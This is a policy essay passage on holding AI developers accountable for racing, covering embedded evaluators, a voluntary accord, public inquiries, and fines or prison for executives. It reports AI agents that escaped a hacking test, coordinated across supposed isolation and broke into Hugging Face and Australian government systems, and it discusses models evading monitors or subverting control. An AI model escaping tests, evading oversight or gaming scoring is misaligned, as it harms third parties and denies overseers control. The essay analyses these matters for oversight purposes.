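Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all its discussions, but it did reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

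Anthropic's published terms are considerably better. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

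Most evaluators will get less than this. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR published its first assessment under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on the danger of racing. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and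 couldn't discuss.

This is second-order publicity in practice, since the public knows that Anthropic withheld evidence, on what grounds, and which conclusions depended on it. But Sagar's objection still applies, because METR admits that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. An outside expert might read it differently from METR, but none can see it. Anthropic's reason may well be sound for technical methods, but only a company in a race would have that reason, so competition limits what the public can learn about the race.

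METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, but it can publish its reviews, which sometimes changes what a company does. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version along the lines its updated review anticipated. That is a real consequence, though correcting a report is a much smaller burden on a company than delaying a model.

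### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish what it learns.

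The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

Those limits are substantial. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off an alarm to save time. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions. Employees also need prior approval to talk to Apollo freely.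 If anyone without it approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). An employee who fears the company's reaction will probably not approach Apollo.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet agreed on standards for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

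Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he argues that it falls short of what Altman promised in September. He points out that OpenAI tied the programme to a weaker commitment it had made at the White House and didn't mention Altman's pledge. I think he is right about the gap, because Apollo's team mostly can't ask a colleague at lunch why a project is being rushed, as a real employee could.

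The limits on conversation looked worse after OpenAI fired three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

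### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators and decide whether to renew the arrangement. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be tactful, even if it has full control over what it writes.

Financial ties can further weaken outside evaluation. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays to do the work and that already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against combining evaluation with other significant business. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it could still lose valuable work by offending Anthropic. Nonprofits that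 bring their own funding, as some have discussed doing with Anthropic, avoid that particular pressure.

Goodfire has a different kind of tie. Mowshowitz repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He takes the refusal as evidence of Goodfire's motives, but thinks its assignment looks like contract work.

### The White House Accord and audit laws

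On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. controls that monitor models during training and use;
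2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), fits on one page. It does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses its own examiner. At Meta and SpaceX, the committee's members would also be directors whom the controlling shareholder can replace.

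By early December, the companies had carried out little of this together. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that the board committees would aim to meet by 31 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI had already given outside evaluators access. Google and Meta had at least taken part in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how four developers, not including xAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

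A law could prevent a company from cancelling an audit it disliked. A version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but amendments removed the requirement. An Illinois bill of 2025 proposed yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety plans. Such an audit could reveal that a company had broken its plan, but a company that followed a reckless plan would still pass. Anthropic's proposal for federal law goes somewhat further, because an independent evaluator would publish a review of a company's risk reports. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding.

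The table scores each arrangement on the three parts of accountability and shows who could end it.

| Body | Can it get the facts? | Can it judge independently? | Can it impose a consequence? | Who can end it? | Does it report to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Poorly, by Toner's account | Yes | Dismissed Altman, for five days | Staff and investors, in effect | Gave one brief reason |
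| OpenAI Foundation | Mostly through the company | Weakly, because the boards overlap | Can halt a release or replace directors | Its own board, under the attorneys general's supervision | Largely at its discretion |
| Anthropic's trust | Mostly through directors | Fairly well, with no financial stake | Can replace the directors it elects | A supermajority of stockholders | Largely at its discretion |
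| METR at Anthropic | Widely, with some exclusions | Controls its conclusions, but Anthropic chose it | Publication | Anthropic | Yes, with redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Within narrow limits | OpenAI chose them | Publication | OpenAI | Yes, with redactions |
| Accord auditors and committees | Depends on each company | Each company chooses | The committee should get problems fixed | Each company | The auditor reports to the committee |

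### Whether a body inside the race can judge the race

Critics can object that all these bodies start from the leader's assumption that the company has to race. Someone who thinks Anthropic should not exist is unlikely to become a trustee. An evaluator who succeeded in getting Anthropic to close would lose the access that makes its work possible. These people also hear about rivals mainly from executives who believe the race is necessary. They may therefore judge how carefully the company races without asking whether it should race at all.

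OpenAI's old board is a counterexample, because its directors were inside the race and could still imagine that OpenAI might do more good by ceasing to exist. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told the company's leaders that letting it be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors' failure suggests that the greater obstacle was everyone else's interest in the company's survival. An Anthropic trustee is likewise free to conclude that the company would serve humanity best by leaving the frontier.

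The objection is stronger against the evaluators because of the questions they have agreed to answer. Apollo will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models are subversive and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run. This evidence could help show how dangerous the company's AI is, but not whether the company's haste has made its rivals less careful or whether the company has rejected a safer joint slowdown. METR's study of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research comes closer to answering these questions, but it still examines one company at a time.

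An evaluator who works at several companies could better check leaders' claims that they must race. If Anthropic and OpenAI each say they must race because the other is careless, someone who has seen both companies' safeguards can tell whether one of them is wrong. METR is now in roughly that position, and could say something useful about how the safeguards compare without revealing either company's methods. But according to Reuters, one of the measures that was under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but remove the people best placed to check what the companies believe about each other.

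### Whether only insiders can act in time

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that nobody outside a company will find out about a danger soon enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Long before a company prepares to release a dangerous model, the model could also escape within the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does embedded evaluation. But the timing of California's lawsuit supports the conclusion, since the state sued four months after the attack.

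This is a good argument for putting examiners inside the companies, but not for letting the companies choose them. The American nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants, where they see the plant every day and the owner can't remove them for being difficult. A government could do the same at a frontier developer, though it would first have to find inspectors who understood the models as well as METR does, while paying far less than the companies do.

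Outside evaluators may find a problem in time but lack the power to act on it. If Apollo's team discovers in its second week that a model is evading OpenAI's monitors, the team can warn the company immediately, but OpenAI decides whether to stop the training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in such decisions. OpenAI could give findings more weight by letting assessors take urgent ones straight to the foundation's safety committee, and by giving that committee clear authority to stop training as well as releases.

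## Public inquiries into decisions defended as necessary

Boards and evaluators at AI companies mostly hold their powers with the company's consent, whereas legislatures, courts and public inquiries have powers that don't depend on it. These public bodies also have long experience of leaders who broke a rule and said they had no choice.

### Gross's model of extra-legal measures

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) considered in *Chaos and Rules* what a democracy should do when an official thinks that only an illegal act can prevent a disaster. Gross finds it naive to say, as some lawyers do, that ordinary law is always enough, because governments that face a grave threat act whether or not the law allows it. He also objects to stretching the law to cover the emergency, as others would, because he thinks the stretched law usually outlasts the emergency.

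Gross would keep the rule unchanged but let the official break it for the public good, provided that the official publicly discloses the act and the reasons for it. The official must then submit to retrospective ratification, in which the public or its representatives approve or reject the act. If they reject it or decline to decide, the official may lose office, pay damages or face criminal charges. If they approve it, the legislature may pass an act of indemnity, which protects the official from prosecution and lawsuits, or voters may re-elect the official.

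Walzer could find nobody, apart from a priest hearing confession, to punish a politician for a justified wrong. Gross gives that job to the public. He distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether every available option involves a serious wrong. An official who chose the right option may still have to answer to the public for the wrong it involved.

Gross's best example is George Little, an American naval captain during hostilities with France around 1800. Congress had authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's orders also covered ships sailing *from* them, and Little captured a Danish vessel that had just left one. The Supreme Court held that the president's orders could not make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress later reimbursed him, so the rule survived and the victims were compensated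 without Little ultimately paying for a mistake in his orders. But he couldn't have known when he seized the ship that Congress would reimburse him, and Gross relies on this uncertainty to deter officials from breaking the law too readily.

Thomas Jefferson compared an official who exceeds his authority out of necessity to a guardian who makes an unauthorised deal for a child and must later tell the grown child, "I pretend to no right to bind you: you may disavow me". An AI executive can easily say that the company races for everyone's good, but would find it much harder to give people a way to disavow the decision, especially once the technology exists.

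### Lincoln's message to Congress

Congress was not in session when the American Civil War began in April 1861. Bunk's *The Making of Emergencies* recounts that President Lincoln blockaded the southern coast, enlarged the army and navy, and spent money on weapons. He also suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention. On 4 July, he told a special session of Congress that these measures, "whether strictly legal or not", had responded to a popular demand and a public necessity, and that he trusted Congress to ratify them. On 6 August, Congress approved what he had done with the armed forces and the militia.

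Lincoln disclosed his acts, gave reasons and asked for a verdict, much as Gross recommends. But he also had considerable influence over the verdict. On 15 April he had summoned Congress to meet eighty days later, by which time the war was well under way. Legislators who disliked how he had raised an army could hardly disband it. His party also held 31 of the 48 votes in the Senate and 106 of the 178 in the House, according to Henry Raymond's *The Life, Public Services and State Papers of Abraham Lincoln*. A hostile newspaper, the Banner of Liberty, complained that Lincoln felt free to violate the Constitution whenever he thought the people demanded it.

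Lincoln was less willing to submit on habeas corpus. Chief Justice Roger Taney had already ruled in May that only Congress could suspend it. According to the introduction to Lincoln's *Message to Congress in Special Session*, the president argued that he could too, as commander in chief. A leader who says that an act was legal need not ask anyone to ratify it. Gross observes that later presidents have nearly always claimed, as Lincoln did here, that the Constitution already gave them the power. AI leaders who present racing simply as the responsible choice do much the same.

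### Whether the public ratifies too easily

In *The Constitution of Law*, the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects that officials who adopt Gross's model will come to expect an act of indemnity, and will usually get one. If officials can count on being forgiven, that expectation works much like permission.

Gross answers that nobody can be sure of the verdict, and that even a small chance of prison will make an official hesitate. But he also describes a case in which the uncertainty has almost disappeared. Since 1971, Americans have been able to sue federal officials personally for violating certain constitutional rights, but the government pays the damages almost automatically. Gross defends the logic of this system and treats the automatic payments as a fault in how it works, but an official deciding whether to break the law will consider what happens in practice.

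He also concedes that people might ratify something atrocious, since his model sets no limit on what the public may approve. He replies that if people no longer care about liberty, no other arrangement will save it either. That is probably true when a whole nation has given up on liberty, but it doesn't address the case where a frightened majority decides to mistreat a minority.

In *Extra-Positive Legal Measures* (2022), Christopher McCardle considers how indemnifying officials affects their victims. If a court finds that the government abused a prisoner and awards damages, and the legislature then indemnifies the officials, the prisoner may keep the money but no longer has a final public judgment that the officials wronged him. McCardle would let courts decide whether an illegal emergency measure was consistent with fundamental constitutional principles, so that the victim gets a definite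 answer from someone other than the politicians who benefited.

The objection is even stronger for AI. Racing is mostly legal, so a developer doesn't need an act of indemnity. It gets approval piecemeal, as customers subscribe, governments sign contracts and investors buy shares. These people see the benefits every day, while the catastrophe remains hypothetical. They also haven't heard a full account of the danger and then voted on it, the step that gives ratification its value in Gross's model.

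### Necessity as a defence but not as authority

Israel's General Security Service, which investigates terrorism, once let its interrogators use "moderate physical pressure". Its directives allowed this only if it was immediately necessary to save human life, according to Versa's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). When human rights groups and others challenged the methods, the government argued that it had general powers to authorise interrogations. It also relied on the necessity defence in Israel's penal law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v State of Israel* (2020).

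On 6 September 1999, Israel's Supreme Court ruled against the government, banning shaking suspects and forcing them into painful positions, among other methods, according to HaMoked's *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel et al. v. Government of Israel* (1999). But an interrogator who faces criminal charges may still plead necessity, and the attorney general may decide in which circumstances not to bring charges. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Supreme Court*, the court held that this defence does not authorise anyone to infringe human rights, and that a method is not permitted just because using it might not be a crime in some situation.

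The court reasoned that necessity concerns a person who improvises in response to sudden danger and whose conduct a court examines afterwards. A directive is a general rule for future cases. If an agency can foresee those cases well enough to write a rule for them, it has time to ask the legislature for the power, and the legislature can refuse.

Racing looks much more like the directive than the improvised act, since developers plan their large training runs well in advance and expect to keep doing so for years. An executive might reasonably plead necessity for a single decision in a crisis, such as releasing a defensive tool without the usual tests during a cyberattack. But that plea can't serve as ongoing permission to build increasingly dangerous systems. If racing is to be a policy, the company needs prior permission from someone with the power to refuse.

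A developer can reply that the ruling doesn't apply to companies, because a state agency needs legal authority for what it does to people, whereas a company may do anything the law doesn't forbid. This is legally correct, but the moral reasoning still applies, because a company that can foresee the danger it will impose on others has time to ask for permission. Pointing out that the competition never lets up doesn't help either. The Israeli government also faced enemies who would not stop, and the court acknowledged the country's unique security problems but still ruled against it.

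The ruling has a weakness that also matters for AI. If nobody brings charges, an interrogator never has to prove that using force was necessary, so the defence works as advance permission after all. Israeli human rights groups have complained since the ruling that interrogators still use force in cases they call necessary, and that prosecutors hardly ever charge them.

### Three inquiries

Unlike Lincoln, few governments volunteer what they have done. More often, journalists uncover it, and an inquiry then has to reconstruct the decision from documents and reluctant witnesses.

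The United States Senate created the Church Committee in January 1975, a month after the New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency was spying on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The committee interviewed about 800 people and uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders. It published a report on the plots, although President Ford had asked it to keep the report secret. It could not establish whether earlier presidents had ordered the plots, because officials had discussed them in hints so that a president could later deny knowing. Anyone investigating a company whose executives avoid putting things in email should expect the same difficulty.

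Britain's Iraq Inquiry examined the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Gordon Brown, who set it up as prime minister in 2009, had sat in the cabinet that approved the war. The inquiry's five members could not compel anyone to testify, and they spent a long time negotiating over which secret papers they could publish, including notes from Tony Blair to President George W. Bush. Their 2016 report concluded that military action in March 2003 "was not a last resort", and that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with more certainty than the evidence justified. Blair expressed sorrow and apologised for mistakes, but said he would take the same decision again.

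The Senate's intelligence committee began studying the CIA's detention programme in 2009, after learning that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and checked them against the twenty successes that the agency had most often cited to show that harsh interrogation worked. They concluded that the claims were wrong, because in some cases the CIA already had the information, and in others the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began. The CIA and the committee's Republicans disputed this. Still, the comparison is a model for testing a necessity claim, because it checked the agency's public claims against records made at the time.

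| | Church Committee | Iraq Inquiry | Senate report on CIA detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | The Senate | The prime minister | The Senate's intelligence committee |
| Power to compel evidence | Yes | No | Yes, but it relied on an agreement with the CIA |
| Access to secrets | Wide, after negotiation | Wide, but officials had a say in what it published | CIA files, but no new interviews with CIA staff |
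| Delay | Up to about twenty years after the acts | Thirteen years after the invasion | Twelve years after the first harsh interrogations |
| What it published | Detailed reports in 1975 and 1976 | 2.6 million words | A summary of about 500 pages, out of more than 6,700 |
| What followed for individuals | Almost no prosecutions | Severe criticism, but no prosecutions | No charges for the interrogations |

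The Iraq Inquiry had the weakest powers of these inquiries but judged a leader's decision most directly. It could do this because its terms of reference covered how the government had decided to go to war, and because it could read the government's papers. An inquiry with strong powers but narrow terms may investigate an operation thoroughly without considering whether anyone should have ordered it.

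Hardly anyone was punished. In 1980, a jury convicted two senior FBI officials over illegal break-ins of the kind the Church Committee had condemned. President Reagan pardoned them the next year, saying that they had acted on high principle to end terrorism. The pardon was retrospective ratification by one man, and it supports Dyzenhaus's prediction. Inquiries can still help victims even when prosecutors bring no charges. After the Senate's report, two former CIA prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in custody, won a settlement from the psychologists who had designed the interrogations.

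### The investigations of 2026

The first investigations of a serious AI accident came much faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August, about six weeks later, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports on the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

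The public learned a great deal from these reports about what the agents did. But the outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and METR studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, not the executives' reasons for building such agents at that speed.

On 6 October, an Australian parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI at a public hearing in Sydney. In June, OpenAI's agents had also entered Australian government websites and reached unpublished statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief. Kwon, who had also had to explain the company's exit agreements in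 2024, began with an apology.

The committee's twelve members came from the governing party, the opposition and the independents. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, they asked why OpenAI had not gone directly to ministers. Kwon said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. He promised that OpenAI would notify future victims at once, even before it understood what had happened, and said it would support a law requiring this. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it. By then, the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

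That admission shows how much Gross's first condition matters. Parliament could question OpenAI about the breach only because the company had disclosed it, though late. In other respects, the hearing did not fit his model. Kwon apologised for an accident and for reporting it slowly, whereas a leader who claims necessity defends a choice he would make again. In the questions that were reported, the committee did not ask Kwon to defend the choice to race. It was studying AI's effects on Australia generally, and the same round of hearings covered musicians' copyright.

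Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a wider investigation. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The FTC can demand internal documents, so it could discover that a company privately thought its products more dangerous than it said. It can treat a false claim about safety as a deception of consumers. But a company that described the danger honestly would not be deceiving anyone, so the FTC's usual powers would give it little reason to ask whether the race was justified. The California lawsuit of November also concerns the accident and how OpenAI handled it.

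The accident has received far more official attention than the decision that led to it. Accident investigators can examine such a decision too, if they are willing to. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, an investigation board traced the physical cause to a piece of foam that had struck the wing. It then examined why managers had tolerated the problem and found that they were under pressure to meet a launch date for the space station. NASA had distributed a screen saver that counted down the seconds to that date. The board published its findings within seven months. Hawley or the Australian committee could similarly ask OpenAI whether its staff would have isolated the agents better if they had not been competing with Anthropic.

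### What an inquiry into the race would need

An inquiry into the race would first need terms of reference that cover the decision to race as well as any accidents that result. It should ask all the main developers for the six items of an honest disclosure, from the evidence about rivals to the conditions for stopping. Investigators could then check what each company believed about its rivals against the rivals' own records.

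The people who appoint the inquiry should have as little stake in the result as possible. Brown was therefore a poor choice, and a government that hopes AI companies will invest in its country isn't ideal either. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has suggested that in an emergency the government should share its intelligence with legislative committees on which the opposition has a majority. Such a committee would have been harder for Lincoln to persuade than the Congress he had.

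The inquiry would need the power to compel testimony and documents, including from former employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. Developers should have to preserve internal messages and risk estimates from the start, since the CIA's tapes no longer existed when the Senate wanted them. The United States is in the best position to do this because most of the leading developers are there. Australia can't easily compel an executive in California to testify in person, but any country with a large market could make cooperation a condition of doing business.

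Investigators would also need enough technical staff of their own to understand what they read without relying on the company to explain it. The investigators should decide what to publish, and a company that objected could ask a judge to keep a particular passage secret.

An inquiry is hard to combine with a prosecution. The Senate's staff could not interview CIA officers because prosecutors were investigating some of them. In the Iran-Contra affair, Congress made Oliver North, a White House aide, testify by promising not to use his words against him. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. Legislators who want an AI executive's full account may therefore have to give up some chance of punishing that executive, and they should decide which matters more before they call the witness.

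The speed of an inquiry also matters. The Church Committee took about fifteen months, while the Iraq Inquiry took seven years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. If an AI inquiry took seven years, the companies whose decisions it was judging would have built several more generations of models by the time it finished.

### Judging before a catastrophe

The greatest difference between AI and these precedents is that nobody may be left to hold an inquiry if a developer's gamble goes as badly as its own leaders say it might. Congress was still there to judge Lincoln, as Britain was to judge Blair.

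Any later public verdict on the race is biased in the developer's favour, because only a public that survived the race can give one. Suppose a company trains five models, each with a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 18%. But any inquiry held between training runs would find only successes, and would probably conclude that the company had been careful. It could correct for this only by asking what the company knew and expected before each run.

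It would be better to hold a public inquiry before a training run, as governments have done for other dangerous technologies. From 1983 to 1985, a British inquiry heard evidence on 340 days about a nuclear reactor that the electricity board wanted to build at Sizewell. Opponents could cross-examine the board's experts on whether the reactor was safe and whether the country needed it. Construction began only after the government gave permission in 1987. The process took far too long for an AI developer to accept in full, but a hearing of a few weeks before the largest training runs could examine the same two questions.

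Legislators could also grant permission for a limited time. Dyzenhaus describes another of Ackerman's proposals, under which emergency powers lapse unless the legislature renews them at short intervals, each time by a larger majority. A similar rule could let developers train models above some level of danger for six months at a time. Dyzenhaus doubts that Ackerman's system would hold, because it relies on courts to enforce it, and Ackerman himself thinks courts usually give way to governments in an emergency. Legislators might give way to AI companies just as readily, particularly if the economy depended on those companies. But they would at least have to vote in public to let the dangerous training continue, and the permission would expire if they did nothing.

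## What punishment could mean for an AI executive

Nobody faced charges over the decisions that the Iraq Inquiry and the Senate's report on CIA detention condemned, and an inquiry into the AI race could easily end the same way. Walzer knew of no one who could punish his politician, but regulators already fine companies and boards already dismiss chief executives. Legislators have also proposed prison sentences for some AI developers.

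### Four tests of a penalty

For an executive, Walzer's determinate penalty and the readiness of Camus's assassins to pay for their crime suggest four tests:

1. People other than the executive set the penalty.
2. It has a fixed size, so that the executive can finish paying it.
3. It falls on the executive personally, not just on shareholders or staff.
4. The executive accepts it before acting.

Accepting punishment in advance is useful evidence of sincerity. An executive who knows that racing will cost them most of their fortune, and races anyway, probably isn't pleading necessity to get rich. They may still be wrong about the risk, or care more about fame than money.

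### Fines on companies

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed $10 million and $30 million, but Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with California's. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

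Anthropic's revenue this autumn was running at about $81 billion a year, or $1 million every six and a half minutes. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it about $2.4 billion, equal to eleven days' revenue.

These fines are capped, and the company doesn't set them. But the company pays them, and it does so for breaking rules on matters such as disclosure, not for racing. A developer that honestly described a 10% risk of catastrophe and followed its own published framework might owe nothing in California.

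### How companies pay for their executives

A court can order an executive to pay personally, but the company or its insurer may end up paying instead. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and Delaware lets a company reimburse its officers for most judgments, fines and settlements if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. The company can also buy them insurance, even against losses that it could not reimburse itself. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud but not honest misjudgment.

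The good-faith condition makes it easiest for a company to reimburse the very person Walzer most wants to see punished, a conscientious leader who did wrong for good reasons.

Suppose a court orders an executive who owns 2% of a company to pay $10 million, and the company reimburses the full amount. The executive loses only about $200,000, as a shareholder. If an insurer pays, the executive loses even less.

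Lawmakers could forbid companies from reimbursing executives for penalties for endangering the public. American stock exchanges already require listed companies to recover some executive pay after correcting serious accounting errors, and forbid them from compensating the executives for what they lose.

### Dismissal, forfeited shares and prison

Walzer suggests that politicians might tell fewer lies if we denied power and glory to the greatest liars. Dismissal does something similar to an executive, but the effect may not last. Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of his dismissal. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, in a scandal that did not concern the safety of AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump lobbied it. De Wijze thinks resignation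 can sometimes be a fitting self-punishment, but a founder who resigns may keep shares worth billions.

Forfeiture would reach those shares. OpenAI once threatened to cancel departing employees' vested equity, so developers already know how to write such terms. A chief executive could agree to give up a tenth of their shares whenever the company starts a training run above a stated level of danger. Each such run would then count as one offence. An outside evaluator would have to rate the danger, since the executive would gain from a low rating. The executive would also have to hand over the shares when the run began, because they might be worthless after a catastrophe.

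Nobody can reimburse an executive for time in prison. American courts sometimes imprison executives for a danger they were responsible for preventing, even if they didn't know about it. In 2015, a judge sentenced the egg producers Austin and Peter DeCoster to three months each after their company's eggs had given many people salmonella. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either man knew about the contamination.

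Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill from the autumn of 2026 by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. A second bill that autumn, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. Company decision-makers who recklessly violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

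Under such a ban, an executive could break the law out of necessity and accept prison, like Walzer's civil disobedient. Accepting prison would be strong evidence of sincerity, but it would not help the people the executive had endangered.

| Penalty | Set by others? | Fixed size? | Falls on the executive? | Accepted in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the company | Yes | Has a maximum | Only as a shareholder | Rarely shown |
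| Civil damages | Yes | Known only after a trial | Seldom, because of indemnities and insurance | Depends on the bills the company supports |
| Dismissal | By the board | Only if it lasts | Yes | Yes, on taking the job |
| Forfeited shares | If outsiders help write the terms | Yes | Yes, if nobody may replace them | Yes, by contract |
| Prison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the executive supports the law |

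### Harm too large to pay for

Civil damages can be far larger than fines, but they have a limit too. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is

1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion.

If the company can pay at most $1 trillion, its expected liability is only

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

The company therefore faces a tenth of the cost it imposes. If it could remove the danger by spending $30 billion on safety, the public would benefit by far more than that, but the company would save only $10 billion in expected damages. Assuming that it could pay $1 trillion is generous, since an AI company's value would probably collapse after its model caused a disaster.

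A penalty imposed only after a catastrophe would be too small, and after an extinction no one would be left to impose it, so it has to come earlier.

### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is the best-known proposal for doing this. Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would make a developer pay punitive damages, on top of ordinary compensation, when its AI caused a smaller harm that signalled a risk of catastrophe. The developer would then pay, in the smaller case, some of the damages that no court could collect after a catastrophe.

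In the example, $90 billion of the expected loss remains uncovered. Suppose the same model also has a 10% chance of causing a warning accident, say by escaping and doing $1 billion of damage before anyone contains it. The damages needed to cover the rest are

$90 billion ÷ 10% = $900 billion.

The company could barely pay this. But if the warning accident were only 1% likely, the damages would have to be $9 trillion, which it could not pay. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause a warning accident first.

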